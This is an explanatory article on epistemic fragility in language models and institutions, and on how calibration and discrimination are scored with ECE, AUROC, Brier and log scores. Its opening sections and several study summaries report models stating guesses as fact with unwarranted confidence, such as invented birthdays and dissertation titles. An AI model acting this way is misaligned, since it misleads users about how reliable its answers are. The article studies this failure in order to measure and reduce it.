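# Epistemic fragility in AI systems: how well they separate reliable from unreliable claims, and how this is tested

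## What epistemic fragility means for a model and for an institution

A model or an institution is epistemically fragile when it cannot separate its reliable claims from its unreliable ones, or cannot keep them separate when conditions change. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The institutions are courts, consultancies, publishers and other bodies whose statements people act on. All of them make some mistaken claims, but a fragile one presents these as confidently as its sound ones, so the people who receive them cannot tell which are which.

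Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a small test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Even without knowing the true date, a reader could tell from the disagreement that at least two answers were wrong, but no single reply was marked as a guess. When three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they gave three different titles, years and universities, and none had the title or year right.

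### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. This process repeats a few hundred times to produce a reply of two hundred words.

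After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability sits on "Paris", and repeated draws give the same answer. After a request for a little-known researcher's birthday the probability presumably spreads over many dates, so each fresh attempt can land on a different one. The user sees one draw. A date that held 99% of the probability and a date that held 2% look alike on the screen. (These are probabilities of text, and it takes further work to get from them to a statement about truth, since a model can spread its probability over ten wordings of one correct answer.)

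The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and it absorbs grammar, facts and mistakes together. It can then continue text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one, for instance with sample conversations and ratings of its replies, and often try to reduce false statements. Post-training can also teach abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". The model generates those words by the same process it uses to generate a date, and whether it abstains at the right times depends on what the training rewarded.

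Many deployed systems add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and places the documents it finds in the model's input before the model answers. Retrieval might well have settled the dissertation question, since none of the three models searched the web. But retrieved documents can disagree, and some are unreliable. A model can also answer wrongly even when its input contains the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one D.

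### Ignorance, error, hallucination and lying

Fragility is different from ignorance, though the two are easily confused. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood as fact, while Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Both have the same knowledge, but only B is fragile. A would not be fragile even if it knew very little. A model that knows a great deal can still be badly fragile if its few errors look just like its correct answers, and it may do more harm than a less knowledgeable model because its users have stopped checking.

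A high error rate is also not enough to make a system fragile. If it rains on 70% of the days when a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the other 30% are dry, but users know how much to rely on the forecast. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it wouldn't separate reliable claims from unreliable ones. So neither the number of errors nor the number of abstentions can measure fragility by itself.

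"Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The word describes a single output, whereas fragility is a property of the system, even when its answers are correct. If a fourth attempt had produced Kalai's correct birthday by luck, the model would have been just as fragile.

Lying requires a speaker who believes the statement to be false, and whether language models believe anything is contested. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) argues that generative AI is closer to a thermometer than to a liar, because it doesn't understand its own outputs and so can't believe or disbelieve them. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Perc, 2025) likewise describes language models as pattern-completion systems that form no beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues,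 2026) calls them "epistemic agents", meaning that they can pursue epistemic goals autonomously and that they shape what a society takes itself to know. The dispute matters a good deal for blame but little for fragility, which can be identified without settling whether a model has beliefs. For example, a thermometer that sticks at −10°C gives good readings down to that temperature and bad ones below it, and its display doesn't show which are which.

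### An unsettled term

"Epistemic fragility" has no settled meaning. *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how the framing of a prompt changes how strongly a model corrects misinformation. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of LLM judges (language models that grade or classify text in place of a human rater), applies it to verdicts that change when someone repeats the question or disputes the answer.

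A formal definition comes from aerospace engineering. Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, starts from the distance between what the evidence allows and what it guarantees. Take an event A, such as "the satellite is inside this box". Let Π(A) be the degree to which the evidence leaves A possible, and N(A) the degree to which it makes A certain. The gap Π(A) − N(A) is the epistemic width of A. It is near zero when A is almost certain or almost impossible, and wide under deep ignorance. An average of this kind of gap over all the states in the model's domain X gives one number between 0 and 1, written $\overline{W}$. Fragility is then the rate at which that number climbs when the domain grows:

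$$\mathcal{F} = \limsup_{|\Delta X| \to 0} \frac{\overline{W}(X') - \overline{W}(X)}{|\Delta X| / |X|}$$

Here X′ is the old domain plus a small set ΔX of possibilities that the model had left out. The numerator is the ignorance that returns and the denominator is the proportion by which the domain grew, so a high F means that a small discovery removes a lot of certainty. An ordinary probability model assigns all its probability to the states on its list. If the satellite turns out to have an engine nobody listed, the old probabilities do not determine what share the new states should receive (Jah proves that infinitely many ways of extending them remain open), and the width reappears.

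Jah applies this to tracking filters, programs that estimate an object's position from noisy measurements, and not to language models. In a two-day orbital scenario with an injected manoeuvre and a biased sensor, a standard filter and the alternative Jah favours both finished accurate to roughly one metre. The standard filter had gone through a kilometre-scale disturbance along the way and left no lasting signal of it, whereas the alternative gave earlier warning. That warning came from indicators other than the alternative's average width, which stayed near 0.8 throughout and could not have separated reliable estimates from unreliable ones on its own. This is only one scenario, but it shows that two systems can be about equally accurate and still differ greatly in how they alert their operators to problems.

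Philosophers use "fragile" in yet another sense. *Fragile knowledge* (Goldstein, 2022) explores the principle that if people know that they don't know that they know something, then they don't know it. This principle concerns knowledge about one's own knowledge and has little to do with separating reliable claims from unreliable ones.

In the engineering and machine-learning uses, a judgement that looked firm fails when something changes (the wording, the pressure, the list of possibilities). The broad definition covers all of these under "when conditions change", but it has to cover more, because none of the narrow senses quite fits the birthday case. Nobody reworded that question or argued with the reply, and the guesses still looked like facts. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) come closer to this case in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*. They write that a model is equally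 fluent whether it is recalling, inferring or guessing without support, although they concede that the evidence for this is weaker for models than for humans. An earlier result is consistent with this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models on exam questions from 57 subjects and found that they tended to answer without expressing confidence or doubt. When they did express either, they expressed certainty too often, including on wrong answers. Those models are long out of date, so the result is not evidence about current ones.

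### Reliability, sensitivity and a stopped clock

Philosophers have written extensively about knowledge, but Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field. This section relies mostly on two older ideas.

The first is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" Many epistemologists now regard the paper as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the view, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it, and a reliable process is one that mostly yields truths. The second idea is sensitivity, from Robert Nozick's 1981 work. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false.

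Suppose a clock has stopped at three, and someone looks at it at exactly three in the afternoon and comes to believe that it is three o'clock. The belief is true, but it fails Goldman's test because a stopped clock shows the right time for about two of the day's 1,440 minutes. It also fails Nozick's test, because at twenty past three the clock would still have shown three and the person would still have believed it.

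The clock fails both tests at once, but they can come apart, and the difference matters for AI. Imagine a disease that one patient in a hundred has, and a program that reports "healthy" for everybody. By simple count the program is right 99% of the time. It is also completely insensitive, since a sick patient would have received the same report. An accuracy score on a benchmark measures something like the first property. Fragility has much more to do with the second. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related line between global reliability, over all or many uses of a process, and local reliability, in scenarios linked to the one at hand.)

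Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion using a third notion, safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur, and fragile otherwise. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it if a design flaw brings it close to failing on every jump. Pritchard accepts that generative AI may be accurate with high probability, but still concludes that trusting it does not lead to knowledge.

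Beisbart gives a track record more weight. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, and where researchers have checked its output against data, most of it has proved very accurate. Beisbart therefore thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction. This conflicts less with the other view than it seems to, because AlphaFold 2 repeats one kind of task, which makes its past accuracy a good guide to its next output. A chatbot answers questions about both the capital of France and researchers' birthdays, and its average accuracy across the two is a poor guide to its accuracy on either. How easily a particular right answer could have been wrong is also partly an empirical matter, and asking the same question several times gives a rough measure of it.

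### Three questions about the same ability

In practice, a system distinguishes its sound claims from its unsound ones if it expresses more confidence in the true claims than in the false ones. Confidence here means any number or phrase that indicates how likely a claim is to be true. The birthday case is an example of a system failing to make this distinction.

Retrieval can put a careful official report and an invented news story that contradicts it into the same input. A model's ability to recognize its own limits won't help much in that case. To tell the good source from the bad one, the model needs some basis for judging which is likely to be right and why.

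Epistemic fragility also concerns whether a model's judgement holds when the wording or the pressure changes, such as when a user rephrases the question, claims to be an expert, or simply insists. Steadiness alone isn't enough, because good judgement should change in response to new evidence but not to rewording or mere insistence. This is a form of sensitivity, applied over the course of a conversation.

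A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single score is not enough. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, tested nine models over 1,800 scored turns in eight fields to measure how well their knowledge holds up under stress, as opposed to how much they know. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were rated brittle, while the smaller o4-mini was rated robust. The best predictor of robustness was the ability to reject fabricated claims, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value. The study covers only nine models and comes from one independent researcher, so it is weak evidence for any ranking, but the distinction between what a model knows and how well that knowledge holds up is still useful.

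### How the definition carries over to an institution

Goldman later extended his approach from individual believers to social systems, asking whether practices in science, education and law lead their members towards true beliefs. The idea of fragility extends from models to institutions in the same way, but an institution's claims pass through people, records and checks rather than a single output process. In larger groups, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, members may specialise into roles, and the network connecting them matters a great deal.

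Hila (2025) distinguishes justification, where somebody can give the reasons for a claim, from reliable transmission of knowledge. A human collective can supply both, but people in an institution have to work mostly with transmitted knowledge. A judge, for example, cannot rerun a laboratory's test, and so relies on the laboratory, the report and whoever was supposed to check it.

An institution can therefore be fragile even when each of its members is fairly sensible. Suppose an analyst puts the size of a market at "perhaps 40 million, from one small survey". Someone summarising the analysis leaves out "perhaps", and someone making a slide from the summary leaves out the survey. The board then sees the figure beside an audited number, in the same format. The analyst could still explain how weak the estimate is, if anyone asked. But the institution has lost the estimate's provenance, the record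 of where it came from and who vouched for it, so the board cannot tell which number is more reliable.

Some institutions work hard to keep such marks. Wikipedia's editors attach tags such as "citation needed" and "unreliable source?" to doubtful passages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What If AI Knew When to Say I Don't Know* describes these tags as the product of 25 years of work on explicit markers. An article covered in tags may well contain more errors than a glossy report, but it can still be less fragile because readers can see where its weak parts are.

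The three questions also apply fairly well to institutions. An institution needs records that distinguish checked claims from unchecked ones, and a way to vet outside information. Its findings also have to hold up under deadlines and when a client would have preferred a different answer.

Language models are now part of many of these chains, and they make each link harder to inspect. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a model that has produced harmful medical or legal advice. The institution has to assign responsibility, but it often cannot tell from the logs whether the cause was deliberate misuse, a confused user, an interface that encouraged too much reliance, or a model whose answer shifted with the phrasing. They stress that humans overstate what they know too, but humans also hesitate, have second thoughts and answer to one another. A junior colleague's weak draft often has visible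 gaps and a query in the margin. A model's draft reads smoothly even when it is weak, so a reviewer who has learned to look for gaps will probably approve it.

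## How to score whether confidence tracks truth

Scoring a model's confidence takes two inputs for each answer: a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right, and a verdict on whether it was right. The number may come from the model's own words or from a calculation on its behaviour, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both inputs. They also looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration scores. (They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.)

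Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency of truth. Write C for the confidence, and let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model is perfectly calibrated when

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value c that it uses. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The two are easy to confuse. A weather service could look up how often it rains in a year, find that it rains on 30% of days, and forecast a 30% chance every morning. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

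Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 of them right.

- Model A attaches 60% to every answer.
- Model B attaches 90% to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right.
- Model C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B, but attaches 99% to the first and 80% to the second.

A is calibrated but has no discrimination. C separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as B does, but it is badly calibrated, since the answers it holds at 80% confidence are right only 15% of the time. Someone using B can catch 34 of the 40 errors by rechecking the 40 answers B is least confident in, while someone using A can't tell from its confidence which answers to recheck.

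### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. The evaluator sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. In each bin, the evaluator takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it,

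$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. For A there is one occupied bin and its gap is zero. For B there are two, and both gaps are zero. For C the gaps are 0.09 and 0.65, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.314.

So ECE gives A and B the same perfect score. A model can get that score by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a discrimination score.

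The usual discrimination score is AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

Here C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of hits against false alarms as a confidence threshold moves. The area under the curve equals this probability. Model B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 36, and 528 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. Model C also gets 0.875, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and C's order is the same as B's.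 For A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for no discrimination. The half credit matters for models that use few distinct confidence values. Without it A would score 0, the same as a model that gave every wrong answer higher confidence than every right one.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

Two older scores respond to calibration and discrimination at once. The Brier score, from weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

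$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The log score is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, but they differ most in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer held at 99% confidence scores 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 100%, the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1, but the log penalty is infinite, so one such error makes the average for the whole test infinite.

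Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster who wants the best expected score has exactly one best move, namely to report the probability she really holds. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose she thinks an answer has probability p of being right and reports x. Her expected penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she reports. The second is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating her confidence worsens her expected score. *Proper local scoring rules*, a 2011 paper on the general theory, uses the proverb "honesty is the best policy" to summarize this result.

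Plausible scores can fail this test. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's theory and practice, gives the linear score as an example still in use. This score equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she believes 60% and reports 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports 100%, it rises to 0.60, so the linear score rewards her for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, reporting 100% instead of 60% raises her expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.40.

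A scoring rule can also be proper without rewarding precise confidence. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) discusses the zero–one loss, which gives one penalty point whenever the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of 50%. Under this rule, reporting your true probability never worsens your expected score, but forecasts of 51% and 99% always score the same, so you have no incentive to distinguish between them.

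No scoring rule can make a forecaster well informed, of course. A's 60% is an honest report from a model that can't tell its answers apart. For the three models the scores are:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| B | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 | 0.364 |
| C | 0.314 | 0.875 | 0.279 | 0.842 |

B ranks first on both proper scores, as it should. But C ranks below A on both, even though C's confidence is far more informative than A's about which answers are right.

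### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy, writing in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology* in 1973, showed how to take the Brier score apart. Group together all answers that share a confidence value c_k, let ȳ_k be the share of right answers in group k, and let ȳ be the share overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

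Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Resolution measures how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is subtracted from the total. It grows as the groups' accuracies move away from the overall average. A has a single group, so its resolution is 0. B and C have the same two groups, so both have a resolution of 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. Miscalibration is zero for A and B. For C it is 0.6 × 0.09² + 0.4 × 0.65², or about 0.174. The totals are 0.24 for A, 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105 for B, and 0.24 − 0.135 + 0.174 = 0.279 for C.

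Every strictly proper score can be split the same way, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) sets out. On the log score, C gains 0.309 from its sorting of claims and loses 0.478 from its miscalibrated probabilities.

Real models show something close to the contrast between A and B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares several confidence signals from five small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 test questions for which every signal was available, the models were right 28% of the time. Confidence stated in words, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a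 low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy, much as A does, so choosing between the two signals by ECE would have meant taking the less useful one. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones, but a signal can get a low ECE this way in a model of any size.

### What rescaling can repair

C's fault is easy to fix with a lookup table built from a batch of its answers with known verdicts. In that batch, the 99% group is right 90% of the time and the 80% group 15% of the time, so the table replaces 99% with 90% and 80% with 15%. This gives C the same confidence values as B and lowers its Brier score from 0.279 to 0.105. The table is a simple form of histogram binning. A rule like this can't separate A's 40 wrong answers from its 60 right ones, because it would change every 60% to the same new value. Separating them requires new information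 about the answers.

Discrimination therefore comes closest of these quantities to measuring epistemic fragility. A is fragile in this sense, but C is not, because it separates its right answers from its wrong ones well and only gives the two groups inaccurate confidence levels.

In practice developers often prefer smoother corrections to a lookup table. The best known is temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number. For a confidence p that an answer is right, it works on the log-odds:

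$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The new confidence is q. A temperature T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them towards the extremes. The developer picks the T that gives the best log score on a set of held-out answers. Guo and colleagues applied a multi-class version to image and text classifiers, dividing a network's raw class scores by T before converting them to probabilities. On a set of images in 100 categories, this cut one 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its category choices. Adjusting T alone worked about as well as more elaborate corrections, or better, on most of their datasets. They concluded that these networks were miscalibrated in a simple way.

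Temperature scaling cannot fully correct C's confidence. C's 80% needs to fall to 15%, but its log-odds are positive, and dividing them by any positive T leaves them positive, so the corrected value stays above 50%. The best temperature for C, about 3.2, turns 99% and 80% into 81% and 61% and lowers the Brier score only to 0.194. Platt scaling can make the correction because it has two adjustable numbers, one that multiplies the log-odds and one that is added to the result. A multiplier of about 1.23 and a shift of about −3.43 move C's values to 90% and 15%. All these corrections leave C's AUROC at 0.875 because they preserve the order of its answers.

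Every such correction requires answers already marked right or wrong, and it works only while new questions resemble the old ones. Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption of their method. If the questions get harder, C's second group might be right 5% of the time instead of 15%, and the correction would be out of date without anyone noticing.

### Letting the system decline

Confidence often determines which answers a system gives and which it withholds. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

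Model B has two natural points on its curve. If it answers everything, coverage is 100% and the risk is 40%. If it answers only when its confidence is 90%, coverage is 60% and the risk is 6/60, or 10%. Model C has the same two points, and any threshold between 80% and 99% gives the second. Model A has no useful threshold, and declining questions at random leaves the expected risk among the rest at 40%.

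A common summary is the area under this curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes as

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

where R_(i) is the error rate among the i most confident answers. With ties broken at random, it comes to about 0.17 for B and C and 0.40 for A, and lower is better. The number mixes discrimination with plain accuracy, though. A model that was right 95% of the time and attached the same confidence to everything would score 0.05 and beat B easily, without being able to point to a single one of its errors.

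Some models learn in training when to say "I don't know" and have no threshold to adjust, so each gives a single point instead of a curve of risk against coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares these models with threshold-based ones by setting the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates on the questions they answer. Without matched coverage, a model could get a low error rate by answering only a few easy questions and declining the rest. A system that always declines has no defined error rate.

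The choice of threshold is where calibration becomes important again. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ, and declining earns nothing. Answering then pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds τ, and the average payoff is

$$U = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

Suppose τ is 0.5 and each model uses its own stated confidence to decide which questions to answer. B answers the 60 questions it is confident about and scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.24 per question. C's confidence is never below 80%, so it answers all 100 and scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.10. A also answers all 100 and scores 0.10. Despite its discrimination, C does no better than A until someone corrects its confidence values or its threshold.

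Researchers disagree about which property should take priority, and this result helps explain why. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models' stated percentages are often on the wrong scale, while their order may still be informative. The second view suits a developer with labelled answers, who can use them to rescale C's percentages but can't fix A with them, however many there are. Someone reading "80% sure" in a chat window has no labelled answers and will probably take the figure at face value, so C's miscalibration can do real harm there.

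### How the scores mislead

ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 71% confidence, of which 79 are right, and another 100 at 79%, of which 71 are right. In a single bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is zero. Narrower bins that separate the two groups give an ECE of 0.08. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes more generally how opposite errors within a bin cancel out.

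Narrower bins have a different problem, because each one holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in a bin at 80% confidence, the number right will often be seven or nine by chance, and the gap between accuracy and confidence will average almost ten percentage points. ECE sums absolute gaps, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses the bias of binned estimates and shows that, even with unlimited data, the binned measure is a weaker standard than true calibration.

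Language models make expected calibration error (ECE) more sensitive to binning because they use few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidences produced an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Published ECEs are therefore hard to compare without their binning methods, and a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between models may come from the bins.

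Good average calibration can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose A gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones. Its 60% confidence is 30 points too low on the easy questions and 30 points too high on the hard ones, but its overall ECE is zero. If a hospital used A only for hard questions, A would be badly overconfident.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In another task, the models guessed a person's age at death, and the researchers used life tables to find the true probability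 that a guess fell within a given range. For the narrowest range, average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

Psychologists have known about this hard–easy effect in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues mention a simple explanation, which is that when confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. On that account, the effect partly reflects poor discrimination. A is the extreme case because its confidence doesn't change at all.

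One remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. It protects only the groups that someone has listed. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, took a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right and multicalibrated it by topic. Among computer-security answers with predicted confidence between 70% and 80%, the predictor looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% for answers where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible options, compared with 90.6% for the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Adding groups based on the reasoning cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% across four benchmarks, while calibration by topic stayed about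 the same. Most of that gain presumably came from resolution, because the finer groups let the predictor separate answers it had previously lumped together.

A weakness of AUROC is that it depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose Model B answers another 100 questions that ask for next week's winning lottery numbers, gets them all wrong, and assigns 0% confidence to each answer. Its AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.964, although it is no better at sorting its answers to the original questions. A test-maker can raise any sensible model's AUROC by padding the test with hopeless questions.

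The same effect can hide a complete failure to tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten sampled answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have confidence 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten have confidence 0. Pooled over the twenty answers, AUROC is 0.9. Within either question it is 0.5, so confidence can't help pick a right answer from the ten. The paper also tests five open models on mathematics and science questions, using four measures of certainty computed from token probabilities. For every combination of model and measure, certainty was better at telling easier questions from harder ones than at telling right answers from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to chance at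 telling right answers from wrong ones within a question.

The kind of discrimination a system needs depends on the decision. A system that passes difficult questions to a human needs to discriminate between questions, while one that generates several drafts and keeps the best needs to discriminate between answers to the same question. Some hallucination detectors assign one score per question, so they can't tell which answer to a question is better. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that their within-question AUROC is exactly 50%, whatever their pooled AUROC.

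A high AUROC can also rest on very few errors. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the highest AUROC in any subject area was 0.932, on common-sense questions. Only 5 of those 200 answers were hallucinations, so completely misjudging one of them would have lowered the score by up to 0.2.

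## How a confidence value is obtained from a model's answers

A model's reply usually comes without a confidence value. An evaluator can compute one from the token probabilities of the reply, ask the model to state one, or ask the same question many times and measure how often the answer changes. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals, but the first needs token probabilities, which only some services return.

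One small example will do for all the methods. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The right answer is Canberra and the popular wrong one is Sydney. (The figures in this example are invented.)

### Token probabilities

The model computes a probability for each token before the token appears, so reading confidence off these numbers costs almost nothing. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the simplest version, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

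$$\text{conf} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, r is any reasoning the model wrote first, and a_t is the t-th of the answer's L tokens. If the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99, its confidence is 0.594.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. The usual correction is the geometric mean, which is the L-th root of the product for an answer of L tokens. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used it as the token-based measure in a test of 80 models. However, the geometric mean can make a long answer look too certain. If a model answers in a seven-token sentence, with the token that picks the city at 0.6 and the other six at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.92. The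 bare answer "Canberra", with two tokens at 0.6 and 0.99, gets 0.77. The model was equally unsure of the city both times, but the routine words in the sentence raised the mean. Both the product and the geometric mean also score only one wording, so a correct answer looks doubtful when the model's probability is split among several common phrasings.

Token probabilities are even harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose it writes two thousand tokens comparing two cities and ends with "so it must be Sydney". The answer that follows has a probability close to 1 because the preceding sentence has already fixed it, so that probability shows how well the answer fits the reasoning. Any doubt is somewhere in the two thousand tokens, and averaging over all of them hides it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues,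 2026) adds that storing and processing the full token data for thousands of tokens per answer isn't feasible.

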